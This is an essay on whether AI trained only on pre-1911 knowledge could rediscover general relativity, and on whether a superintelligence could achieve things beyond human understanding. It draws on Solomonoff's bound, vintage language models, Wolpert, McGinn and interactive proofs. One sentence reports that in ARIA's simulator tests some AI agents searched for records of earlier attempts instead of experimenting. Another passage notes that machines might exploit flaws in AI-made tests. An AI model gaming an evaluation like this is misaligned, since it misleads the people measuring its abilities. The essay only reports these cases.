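Mathematicians had already stated the problems that AI solved in 2026, but in physics someone often has to work out the question first. In 1911 Newton's law of gravity agreed with almost every measurement, and few physicists were looking for a replacement. Four years later Albert Einstein had one, general relativity, in which gravity is a curvature of space and time.

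### Hassabis's test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training an AI system only on knowledge up to 1911 and checking whether it arrives at general relativity. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would count a system that succeeded as AGI. In an earlier version of the proposal, excerpted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked whether a program that plays Go like a champion could have invented Go, or come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

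In 2025, Genewein and colleagues presented a version set in the early 1900s as a possible test for superintelligence instead. The exact year matters because Einstein had published only some of his ideas by 1911.

### What Einstein had and what he lacked

In 1905 Einstein published special relativity, in which the laws of physics, including the speed of light, are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity. The theory was consistent with electricity and magnetism but not with Newton's gravity, which acts instantly at any distance. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) traces how Einstein resolved the conflict.

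In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. Someone in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space, meanwhile, sees dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. According to Einstein's equivalence principle, nobody can tell gravity from acceleration within a small region. The principle explains why all objects fall at the same rate, and it implies that gravity slows clocks and bends light. In 1911 he calculated that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), about half the right value.

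He still had no general equations for gravity. In 1912 he concluded that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had founded in the 1850s, and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. Within a year Grossmann had identified the right measure of curvature and derived a formula nearly identical to the final one, but the two men rejected it. The formula had to reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging, and a mistaken assumption about such cases convinced them that it did not. Instead they published a more complicated set of ten equations, which Einstein spent two years trying to justify.

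Einstein could check the result against Mercury's orbit. The orbit turns by about 575 arcseconds a century, and the pull of the other planets accounts for all but 43 of them. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades and usually blamed unseen matter near the Sun, such as a planet they named Vulcan. In November 1915 Einstein presented four papers, one a week. In the third he derived the missing 43 arcseconds, and in the fourth he gave the final equations.

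The mathematician David Hilbert was racing Einstein that month and came very close, although he had heard Einstein lecture on the problem that summer. According to Bastión's *Einstein*, Hilbert eventually used Einstein's paper to correct his own. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had already published a different theory of gravity compatible with special relativity. The table compares the candidates.

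| Theory | Extra turning of Mercury's orbit per century | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 arcseconds | none |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 18 arcseconds | about 0.85 arcseconds |
| Einstein, 1915 | 43 arcseconds | about 1.75 arcseconds |
| Measured | 43 arcseconds | 1.6 to 2.0 arcseconds (in 1919) |

Zahavy thinks the real leap was the equivalence principle. He finds it plausible that a language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could derive the rest of the theory, and even catch the error that delayed Einstein by two years. But Einstein published the principle in 1907 and used it again in his 1911 paper, so training data up to 1911 would include it. If Zahavy is right, a language model might pass Hassabis's test without making the leap the test is supposed to detect. Moving the cut-off to 1906 would make the test much harder.

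### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues describe a reason to expect AI to fail such tests, the "abstraction barrier". One of them, Alexander Lerchner, argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because someone who experiences the world must first connect it to symbols. Language models learn from text in which people have already done this, so they might recombine human concepts without forming new ones. Their superiority would then come only from speed and memory.

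Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a modern model trained only on science from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They are surely right, but nobody alive in 1650 could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries and many experiments to get from Newton's laws to Einstein's, so a fair test would give the model time and experiments too.

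Even if Lerchner is right about concepts, a superintelligence could do more than work faster than humans. A machine that only recombined human concepts could still have a growing advantage over any one person, as in the example of the 1,000 mathematical methods. But it couldn't obtain results that require a concept no human has.

Zahavy uses the history to reach a conclusion similar to Lerchner's. Zahavy argues that language models are good at deduction, which works out the consequences of known rules, and at induction, which finds general rules in many examples. In Zahavy's view, Einstein needed abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising, because Newton's theory made almost no errors to learn from. Zahavy says that Einstein imagined what a person in the lift would feel, and that a model trained on text has no such sensations to draw on.

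That last step is doubtful. Einstein had never been in a lift in deep space, but he knew from physics already in books what would happen there. Human writing also contains many descriptions of falling. Learning from descriptions might be harder for a model than learning from experience, but Zahavy doesn't show that it is impossible.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity, which Genewein and colleagues use to specify what AI may lack:

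- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as an analogy does.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules or a style, such as a new piece of music in an established form.
- Transformative creativity changes the rules or creates a new way of thinking, as quantum theory did.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI's achievements so far, including move 37 and proofs of new theorems, belong mostly to the first two kinds of creativity. Transformative creativity may distinguish a superintelligence, and a system that invented a theory like relativity would clearly have it.

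But general relativity was also a combination. Riemann had supplied the geometry, and the idea of a field came from electromagnetism. Einstein added the equivalence principle and saw how the three fitted together. If a long enough series of combinations can produce a transformative result, Boden's third kind describes how much change a result brings rather than a separate ability that machines might lack.

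In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a result that is hard to classify. As Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers it a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. But the AI also relied on ideas already in the literature, and Mullainathan does not compare the result to Einstein's leap.

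### Learning from raw data and by interaction

Lerchner's hypothesis concerns systems that learn mainly from what people have written, so one reply is to train them on something else. AlphaZero trained without human games and still developed chess ideas that grandmasters lacked. However, its developers could give it the exact rules of chess, and nobody can do that for nature.

Programs have recovered physical laws from data. BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2* describes one from 2009 that derived the conservation of momentum and Newton's second law from a swinging pendulum. According to Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything*, the physicist Max Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in a famous physics textbook, and their system recovered all 100. But people had already chosen the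 quantities, and a program given figures for mass, distance and force doesn't have to invent the concept of force.

A study by Keyon Vafa, Mullainathan and colleagues gives some evidence for the barrier. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Zhang reports that the model learned something, but it produced a different, wrong law for each system. A model can evidently fit a lot of data without finding the simple rule behind it.

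The orbit model received data but could not run experiments. Zahavy hopes this will change with interactive world models, which simulate an environment and let an AI act in it. An AI could then cut the cable of a simulated version of Einstein's lift and see what happens. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, has built tests in which AI agents experiment on a hidden simulator to find its rules. In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of experimenting.

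Genewein and colleagues agree that interaction and raw sensor data might overcome the barrier. If so, the barrier limits one way of training AI, not machines in general. Lerchner goes further and claims that experience is necessary. A robot with cameras would meet that requirement only if it experienced what it recorded.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks a good enough reasoner would need very little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, people in a simulated universe discover that changes in the stars are a message from outside it. The message is a video, and they have about ten years to study each frame. They learn so much from it that they eventually outwit the simulation's makers, for whom hardly any time has passed.

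Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. He doesn't say it would prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's. He also thinks our civilisation could do the same if it had ten years to think about each frame, so much of the advantage in his story comes from speed.

Three frames are enough to show that the apple accelerates, because the first two give a speed and the third shows that the speed has changed. But they can't provide evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's, because the two differ by roughly one part in a billion near the Earth's surface. At 30 frames a second, the apple falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third, so the difference would be less than the width of an atom.

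### Solomonoff's bound

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal reasoner of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions. AIXI weights environments in the same way. Every computable theory has some weight from the start, so general relativity is among the hypotheses even before the first frame, and the question is how much weight it has.

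Solomonoff proved a limit on the predictor's total error. For data in the form of a string of bits:

Σ E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), summed over every position t in the string

- μ_t is the true probability that bit t is a 1, given all the earlier bits.
- M_t is the probability that the predictor gives.
- E is the average over all the strings that the source might produce.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities.

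If that program has 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347, however long the string is. A prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so on average at most 34,700 predictions will ever be that far off. In a string of a billion bits, that is about one prediction in 29,000.

This supports Yudkowsky less than it appears to. The laws of physics might fit into a few thousand bits, while a single webcam frame can contain 24 million, but K(μ) is the length of a program for the whole video, which also has to describe the apple, the grass and the lighting. If that program takes a million bits, the bound allows a total error of about 350,000. The predictor could then get everything that depends on gravity wrong for three frames and stay within that limit. The bound also allows the errors to occur at any time, so a predictor could be right for years and fail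 the first time it encounters strong gravity.

More importantly, the bound applies to predictions, not theories. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter. Einstein's special relativity needed no ether. In its final form, Lorentz's theory makes the same predictions as Einstein's, so no measurement could distinguish them. Solomonoff's predictor would always give more weight to the theory with the shorter program, and it would predict equally well even if that theory were false.

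Mercury's orbit alone might not have led an ideal reasoner to favor general relativity in 1911. Suppose the program for Einstein's theory is 200 bits longer than the one for Newton's, while adding an unseen planet to Newton's takes 50 bits. These lengths are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Einstein's theory and Newton's theory with the planet both account for the 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's alone leaves unexplained, but the reasoner would give the version with the planet about 10^45 times as much weight. It would agree with the astronomers who believed in Vulcan until it had other data, such as failed searches for the planet or the bending of starlight.

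In Newton's theory, an object's mass determines both how strongly gravity pulls it and how hard it is to accelerate. Experiments had shown that the mass is the same in both roles to within one part in a billion, and Einstein was also troubled that the theory didn't explain why. A program can use one number for both roles, which makes it shorter, so the predictor would have no reason to look for an explanation. Zahavy makes a related argument, that Einstein was doing more than compressing data.

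Finally, no machine can run Solomonoff's method, for the same reason that nobody can build AIXI. A real reasoner has to search, and there are 2^1000 possible programs of 1,000 bits, which is too many to check at any speed. Yudkowsky may be right that the evidence for a new theory is often already available, but a reasoner would still need good judgement about where to look. A mind with better judgement could therefore get far ahead of one that was only faster.

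### Waiting for measurements

However, some evidence doesn't exist yet. Genewein and colleagues point out that a machine might propose new physical laws at digital speed but would still have to wait for experiments to confirm them.

Astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse to check how much the Sun bends starlight. War disrupted an expedition in 1914, and they did not get the answer until 1919. A mind 10,000 times as fast as Einstein's would have waited just as long. But Einstein completed the theory without that answer, and the data on Mercury had been available for decades, so the theory was held up by the time it took to think it through rather than by a lack of data.

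A deeper mind could also need fewer experiments. Suppose 1,000 theories are possible, and each experiment takes a year and has two possible outcomes. Testing one theory at a time could take 999 years, but a mind that can design experiments that each eliminate half of the remaining theories needs only ten. Thinking a million times faster wouldn't shorten either search. Even the deepest mind couldn't guarantee an answer in less than ten years, because no experiment with two outcomes is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining theories.

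Predictions have similar limits. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala 2016) discusses the argument that such limits cap the value of intelligence, because beyond some point more computing power doesn't help. Sotala accepts the limits but replies that humans need not be near them.

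His best evidence comes from a forecasting tournament on world events. The most accurate participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead better than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They had no special expertise in most of the questions, yet they also outperformed professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. So people can be well below the limit even when they have more information than others. On long-term political questions, however, experts did no better than newspaper readers, and a superintelligence might not do much better.

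### Models trained on old text

Hassabis's test requires a model that has never read about general relativity, so researchers can't use an existing one. Several researchers have started training "vintage" models only on historical text. The attempt closest to the test is by Michael Hla, an independent researcher who used only text from before 1900. His notes on one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, list 22 billion tokens of training text. That is roughly 170,000 books, far more than Einstein could have read.

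Hla then trained the model on physics texts and on observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to Zhang, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. Hla even described the lift thought experiment to it. But the model mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena. It failed even though Hla had picked out the important puzzles for it, which Einstein had to do for himself.

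*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. General relativity was well known by then, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford instead tested whether models trained on such text could learn to program in Python, a language from the 1990s, from a few examples. Given 100 attempts per problem, the models solved only a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, talkie reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly with scale.

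Later knowledge is hard to keep out of the training data because some documents have the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions. Despite filtering, talkie still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. In a test with a 1911 cut-off, one leaked paragraph about curved spacetime could make the result worthless.

Old text is also poor training material. Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30 percent as efficiently from standard machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. A model trained only on English text would also lack many of the papers that Einstein's work depended on, because Einstein, Riemann and Grossmann published mainly in German.

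Other vintage models are mostly smaller. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, describes building one with 340 million parameters for about $80, and lists another whose name indicates 7 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than that, so the failures of vintage models are weak evidence of what a stronger system could do with the same knowledge. Adding modern text to make vintage models stronger would defeat their purpose, because it could reveal later discoveries to them.

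*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, avoids retraining by rewriting known discoveries as puzzles without their usual terms. This takes much less compute, but a model that has read about a discovery many times may still recognise it.

### Passing a test that a human has passed

If a system passed with clean data, that would refute the idea that AI trained on human concepts can never go beyond them, at least if the cut-off were early enough to exclude the equivalence principle. The system would also have to choose the theory itself. If it produced a million theories and the examiners picked out Einstein's, the examiners would be supplying the judgement, with the benefit of hindsight.

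However, passing the test wouldn't show that a machine can achieve more than people can, because Einstein had already derived the theory. He took eight years, from 1907 to 1915. A machine that took a month would be about 100 times as fast, which is compatible with the claim that a superintelligence could only do the same things faster. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to humanity, and the machine's theory would be new only in the first sense.

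Failure would also be hard to interpret. Almost every physicist of 1911 failed to derive general relativity, including some who knew far more mathematics than Einstein, so a machine that failed could still be as good as a typical expert.

Researchers would learn more by repeating the test with many discoveries. For each one, historians could estimate how long people took once the necessary knowledge was available. If the machine were 50 times as fast on the easiest discoveries and 50,000 times as fast on the hardest, that would be evidence that the gap grows with difficulty.

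## Achievements that no human can imagine

General relativity can serve as a test because people already have the theory. If a superintelligence's most important achievements depended on concepts that no human could form, nobody could give an example in advance, because any achievement that someone could fully describe would be imaginable. The claim that a machine could achieve things humans never would might then seem to have no content.

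In an article for The Conversation, the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that there may be things people can't even ask about. But he argues that nobody can say anything about them, and that presuming some will always remain unknown is arrogant rather than modest. By contrast, *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that people think their intelligence is general only because they can't imagine tasks outside their comprehension.

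We can be certain that something exists without being able to give an example of it. There are 100-digit numbers that no person will ever write down, but we can't write one down as an example, because then someone would have written it. We know they exist because there are 9 × 10^99 100-digit numbers, and ten billion people writing one every second for a billion years would get through only about 3 × 10^26. The lack of examples is therefore not a decisive objection to the claim that a superintelligence could achieve things humans never could, but that claim does need a general argument in place of examples, like the counting argument here.

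### Wolpert's argument from evolution

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives several general arguments. One starts from the fact that brains use more energy for their weight than almost any other organ. High abstract intelligence has also been very rare in the history of life, while other complicated abilities, such as vision and defence against microbes, are common. Wolpert infers that for most species, the disadvantages of being intelligent outweigh the benefits.

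We would expect natural selection to have given humans few abilities beyond those they needed to survive as social omnivores in Africa. If fully understanding physical reality requires an ability that was useless there and did not come as a side effect of a useful one, humans probably lack it.

Reasoning from how much energy brains need would also have led us to expect that humans couldn't do quantum physics. Wolpert recognises this puzzle and suggests that culture and technology improved each other in a feedback loop. He suspects that the loop only enlarged abilities people already had, so modern science may still cover only a small part of reality. He may be right, but the brain's energy needs are not much evidence for it. If tools and the side effects of evolved abilities could take people from hunting to quantum physics, we can't tell from those energy needs how much further people can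 go.

### One more species in the sample

Wolpert also has a statistical argument. No other species can understand all of human science and mathematics, so every other species falls short of fully understanding reality. He applies Laplace's law of succession. If all n cases observed so far have some property, the estimated probability that the next one has it is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before any observations, the share of cases with a given property is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If all nine cases observed so far have the property, the estimated chance that the next one has it is 10/11. Wolpert counts billions of species. Even with one billion, the rule gives a chance of about one in a billion that humans are the exception.

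This rule works only if humans are like one more random draw from the same collection as other species. It fails for writing, because we know that humans differ from other species in exactly that trait. None of a billion other species writes books, so the rule would make it almost certain that humans don't either.

The species aren't independent cases either. Hundreds of thousands of beetle species lack mathematics for much the same reason, so they should count as far fewer cases. We can tell that dogs fall short because humans understand things that dogs don't. We have no such evidence about ourselves, since we know of no species that understands more than we do.

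A more suitable collection would contain only species with writing, mathematics and science that builds on earlier results. We know of none besides humans, so n is 0 and the rule just gives the starting assumption of one half. Wolpert himself calls the argument crude.

He also argues that because the range of cognitive abilities on Earth has grown over evolutionary history, future organisms will probably have some that no living species has. This argument doesn't require humans to be a typical species, so it is more convincing. But a new ability doesn't necessarily bring new results. Bats can find their way by echoes far better than people can, but people built sonar to do the same thing.

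### Finite strings of symbols

Every statement in human mathematics is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite sequence of such strings. Wolpert finds it suspicious that human language has the same form, because it would be very lucky if a tool people developed for everyday conversation could also describe all of reality. Humans may be able to describe everything they know in this form only because they think in it, just as an ant that thought only in chemical trails could describe everything it knew in chemical trails.

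A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't conceive of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality might require something equally basic that humans can't conceive of. He concedes that his essay is a finite string, so by its own argument it may be incomplete.

Finite strings can't describe everything. One can list them all, starting with the shortest, but no list can include every real number, so almost all real numbers have no finite description. But an ordinary computer also works only with finite strings, so a superintelligence running on one couldn't represent any part of reality that finite strings can't. The argument may reveal a limit on human knowledge, but it gives no reason to think such a machine would get past it. The argument would matter more if someone could build a computer more powerful than a Turing machine, which Wolpert also considers.

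### McGinn's cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn avoids part of the difficulty by choosing a question that people can ask. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp some things that are closed to rats, and humans can grasp some that are closed to monkeys.

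He imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could watch ice melt and wonder why, but it would never find the ordinary explanation, because it would never arrive at the idea of atoms.

McGinn thinks humans are in this position with consciousness. He holds that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces conscious experience. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, and he argues that studying the brain won't reveal the link either. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem suggests humans can't solve it but is far from conclusive.

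Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, set three conditions for closure. The obstacle must lie in the mind, so our inability to observe anything beyond the visible universe doesn't count. It must also hold in principle, not merely for lack of time or money, and it must be complete. The out-of-reach claim is similar but adds that the machine can solve the problem.

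The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to comparing human limits with those of animals. Humans can ask questions and refine them. A dog will never find out whether there is a largest prime number, but it can't understand the question either, so it is not an example of a mind that can ask a question but never answer it.

McGinn's imaginary mind is an example, and history provides partial ones. Greek mathematicians asked whether a ruler and compass were enough to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. The answer is no, but the proof depends on a property of π that nobody proved until 1882. So people can ask a question some two thousand years before they can answer it, and even that long a failure doesn't mean the answer is out of reach.

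### Having a theory without grasping it

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reply that McGinn confuses being unable to find a correct theory with having one but being unable to grasp it intuitively. McGinn concludes that the true theory of consciousness is inaccessible, but his evidence is mostly about how baffling the subject feels.

Mathematicians can work out that a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, but probably none of them can picture one the way they picture a cube.

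Quantum mechanics is the most important example. Its predictions are extremely accurate, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". The theory assigns each possible route of a particle an amplitude, which can be negative or a complex number, and squaring the size of the amplitude gives a probability. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, each with an amplitude of size 1/2. With one route open, it arrives with probability 1/4. With both open, the amplitudes are added before squaring, so the probability is (1/2 + 1/2)² = 1 if they have the same sign and (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0 if they have opposite signs, rather than the 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 one would expect. A student can learn this calculation in minutes, but it is much harder to picture how opening a second route could stop the particle from arriving.

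Boudry and colleagues add that intuition improves with practice. Physicists use comparisons with ordinary waves, and experts often sense that a result is wrong before they can explain why. Tools and collaboration also extend what people can represent. Nobody can hold the whole climate system in their head, but scientists can model it with mathematics and computers. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect each advance in human inquiry to take more effort, with no clear point where progress stops.

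A swamp is enough for the growing-gap claim, provided that people slow down much more than a machine does as problems get harder.

Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting that human brains had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects and would never understand curved spacetime. They would have been wrong, since people with essentially the same brains now understand it. However, such examples can only come from things that people eventually understood. Nobody could list the things that people will never understand, so a long record of successes doesn't show that there are none.

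Boudry and colleagues challenge anyone who thinks a problem is closed to humans to show that no combination of tools, including future ones, would help. This is a reasonable demand of McGinn, who claims that people will never solve the mind-body problem. But future tools could include a superintelligence. If it supplied the missing concept, people would reach the theory only indirectly, through the superintelligence.

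### Comparing classes of problems

One can compare whole classes of problems to describe a difference in reach without naming an achievement. Aaronson, for example, compares multiplication with factoring. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, or about a million for 1,000 digits. Factoring an n-digit number takes far longer. With the fastest method known when he wrote, the number of steps grows exponentially with roughly the cube root of n. Such comparisons cover infinitely many numbers, including those that nobody will ever write down. Similarly, without knowing a single solution, one could claim that the time a machine needs for some class of problems grows like n², while the time people need grows like 2^n.

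The claim that some achievements are out of reach also has exact versions. No ordinary program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Theorists imagine giving a computer an oracle, a device that answers this question instantly. The computer could then settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, by using the oracle to check whether a program that searches for an exception ever stops. As Wolpert describes, there is an endless series of stronger oracles, each of which would let a computer solve problems that it could not solve with a weaker one in any amount of time.

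Nobody knows how to build such an oracle, so the hierarchy shows that the idea of achievements beyond human reach makes sense, but not that any real machine could attain them. Wolpert doesn't count the hierarchy as inconceivable, because people can describe it.

Yampolskiy proposes the more practical comparison of estimating how fast a person can learn a task and checking whether a 120-year lifetime would be enough. A person who studied one example a second without sleeping would see about 3.8 billion in that time. A task that required a trillion examples would be beyond any individual, though not necessarily beyond many people who shared the work or used computers.

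### Looking back to 1600

Another approach is to ask which of today's achievements a scholar in 1600 could have stated as goals, and which they could have understood if taught. The answers below are judgements, but most are fairly clear.

| Later achievement | Could the scholar have stated it? | Could the scholar have understood it if taught? |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling to the Moon | Yes | Yes |
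| Preventing smallpox | Yes | Yes |
| Two strangers agreeing on a secret while others listen to every message | Perhaps, but it would have seemed impossible | Yes, the arithmetic is simple |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | No | The statement, after some years of mathematics |
| Quantum mechanics | No | Probably as well as physicists do now |

The last column is mostly positive because human brains have hardly changed since 1600. A child born then and raised today could presumably become a physicist.

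People often cannot state an achievement that they could understand, and new concepts let them state goals that nobody had before. Each of the four centuries from 1600 to 2000 produced achievements that scholars at its start could not have stated. Laplace's rule suits these centuries better than it suits species, because the centuries all involve people with similar brains. The rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next century will also produce such achievements. It would be surprising if people today could state everything that a superintelligence might achieve.

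However, this comparison can't show that any achievement is beyond human understanding, because humans, with or without AI, have been able to state and use every entry in the table. A better test would be for machines to try to teach people theories that the machines had discovered. If the best students still couldn't grasp a theory after 20 years, about as long as it takes to turn a child into a physicist, that would be some evidence that the theory is beyond human understanding, though the machine might just be a bad teacher.

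### Checking what one could not have found

People can sometimes check a result that they could not have found. A completed sudoku is easy to check, but some claims have no known proof short enough to read. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited computing power can verify some of these claims by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover will almost always convince the checker of a true claim, and no prover, however clever, has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

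The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. Showing that they are not is harder, because 100 points can be relabelled in about 10^158 ways, far too many to try. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, published in 1991, showed that an interactive proof can do it. In its simplest form, each round has three steps:

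1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to say which graph it came from.

Suppose one graph is a ring of six points and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points, each with two links. However the checker relabels the points, the ring stays in one piece and the triangles stay in two, so the prover always answers correctly. Large graphs may differ in ways that are much harder to detect, but the checker's task stays easy.

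If the graphs are isomorphic, a relabelled copy is equally likely to have come from either. Even a superintelligence can only guess, so a cheating prover passes each round with probability one half. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million, and its chance of passing 30 is about one in a billion.

The coin toss must be secret, or the prover could cheat every time. More generally, Goldreich and colleagues note that a checker that never used chance could verify only statements that have ordinary short proofs. The checker learns almost nothing from the answers, because it already knows which graph it chose. It becomes nearly certain that the graphs differ without finding out how.

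### What IP = PSPACE adds

IP is the class of problems whose answers a checker can verify interactively. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the two classes are the same.

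The problems in PSPACE include working out which player can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. A complete winning strategy might have more branches than there are atoms in the universe. But a machine that could work out the winner could still convince a person with an ordinary computer that its answer was right.

The key technique turns a statement into a claim about an enormous sum. Suppose a prover claims to know the sum of a formula's values over every setting of 60 on/off switches, about 10^18 terms.

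1. The prover sends a short polynomial that gives the sum over the other 59 switches for any value of the first.
2. The checker confirms that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The checker picks a random number for the first switch and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there.
4. They repeat this for each remaining switch, until there is a single value that the checker can calculate alone.

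A prover who lied about the total has to send a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than ten points, so a checker who picks a point at random from about a trillion numbers will almost always catch the lie. Over all 60 rounds, the prover's chance of going undetected is less than one in a billion.

People with unlimited time could solve any problem in PSPACE by hand, so the out-of-reach claim is false for this class. But if a machine kept passing such tests on larger and larger problems while the time people needed grew exponentially, that would be good evidence for the growing-gap claim, even if the machine never revealed its method. A superintelligence might not manage this, because the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real machine has.

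Interactive proofs also require an exactly stated question whose answer follows from the statement alone. They can't establish that a medicine is safe, which depends on facts about the world, or that a poem is good. They also can't settle some exact questions, such as whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Because someone has to pose the question, they can't directly test an achievement that nobody can state.

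Predictions might provide indirect evidence of such achievements. Wolpert suggests that a more capable mind might find order in what people call random or arbitrary, such as quantum events or the constants of nature. Suppose a machine correctly predicted 20 quantum coin tosses in a row. This would happen by luck about once in a million attempts, so people would have strong evidence that the machine had found a pattern, even if no human could form the concept behind it. Standard quantum mechanics implies that nobody can reliably predict such tosses, but the example shows that an inconceivable idea could have consequences that people can check.

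### Whether people would recognise a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues ask whether people would recognise a superintelligence if they had one. They answer "certainly not" if people gave it only mundane tasks. Nobody has a test of general ability far above the human level, and tasks that would reveal it have to be abstract and open-ended. Similarly, if two students answer every question on an exam correctly, their scores can't show which one knows more.

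Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires comparing the machine with tens of thousands of experts, which would take ten years for each task. They suggest having AI create the tests, or setting open-ended goals such as scientific progress. However, AI-generated tests may contain mistakes that a machine can exploit, and scientific progress is slow to measure. Interactive proofs could provide problems of any size without a human score for comparison, but each would test only one narrow skill.

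Yampolskiy argues that humans could not meaningfully take part in some domains. Intelligence tests leave these domains out because they include only tasks that people can do. One of his examples is that AI can already predict from a picture of someone's retina whether they smoke, which unaided people can't do.

He also quotes a thought experiment from LeCun in which a device scrambles the million nerve fibres from an infant's eye in a fixed random order. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points. With a computer, though, people could probably undo the scrambling. Neighbouring points in an image tend to have similar brightness, so a program could compare all 500 billion pairs of fibres to find which ones carry signals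 from neighbouring points.

These examples show that unaided people have limits, but people built the programs that read retinas, and people can check the results. A domain that humans could not take part in even with tools would be harder to notice. It might still affect them, as the price of grain affects what a cow eats although the cow can't take part in the market.

Wolpert argues that no other species has a science as advanced as ours, because human science has visibly transformed the Earth and other species have done nothing comparable. But he also considers whether some whales or dolphins might understand more than we do and lack only the bodies to use that understanding. A superintelligence that couldn't act on its discoveries, or didn't want to, could be equally hard to recognise.
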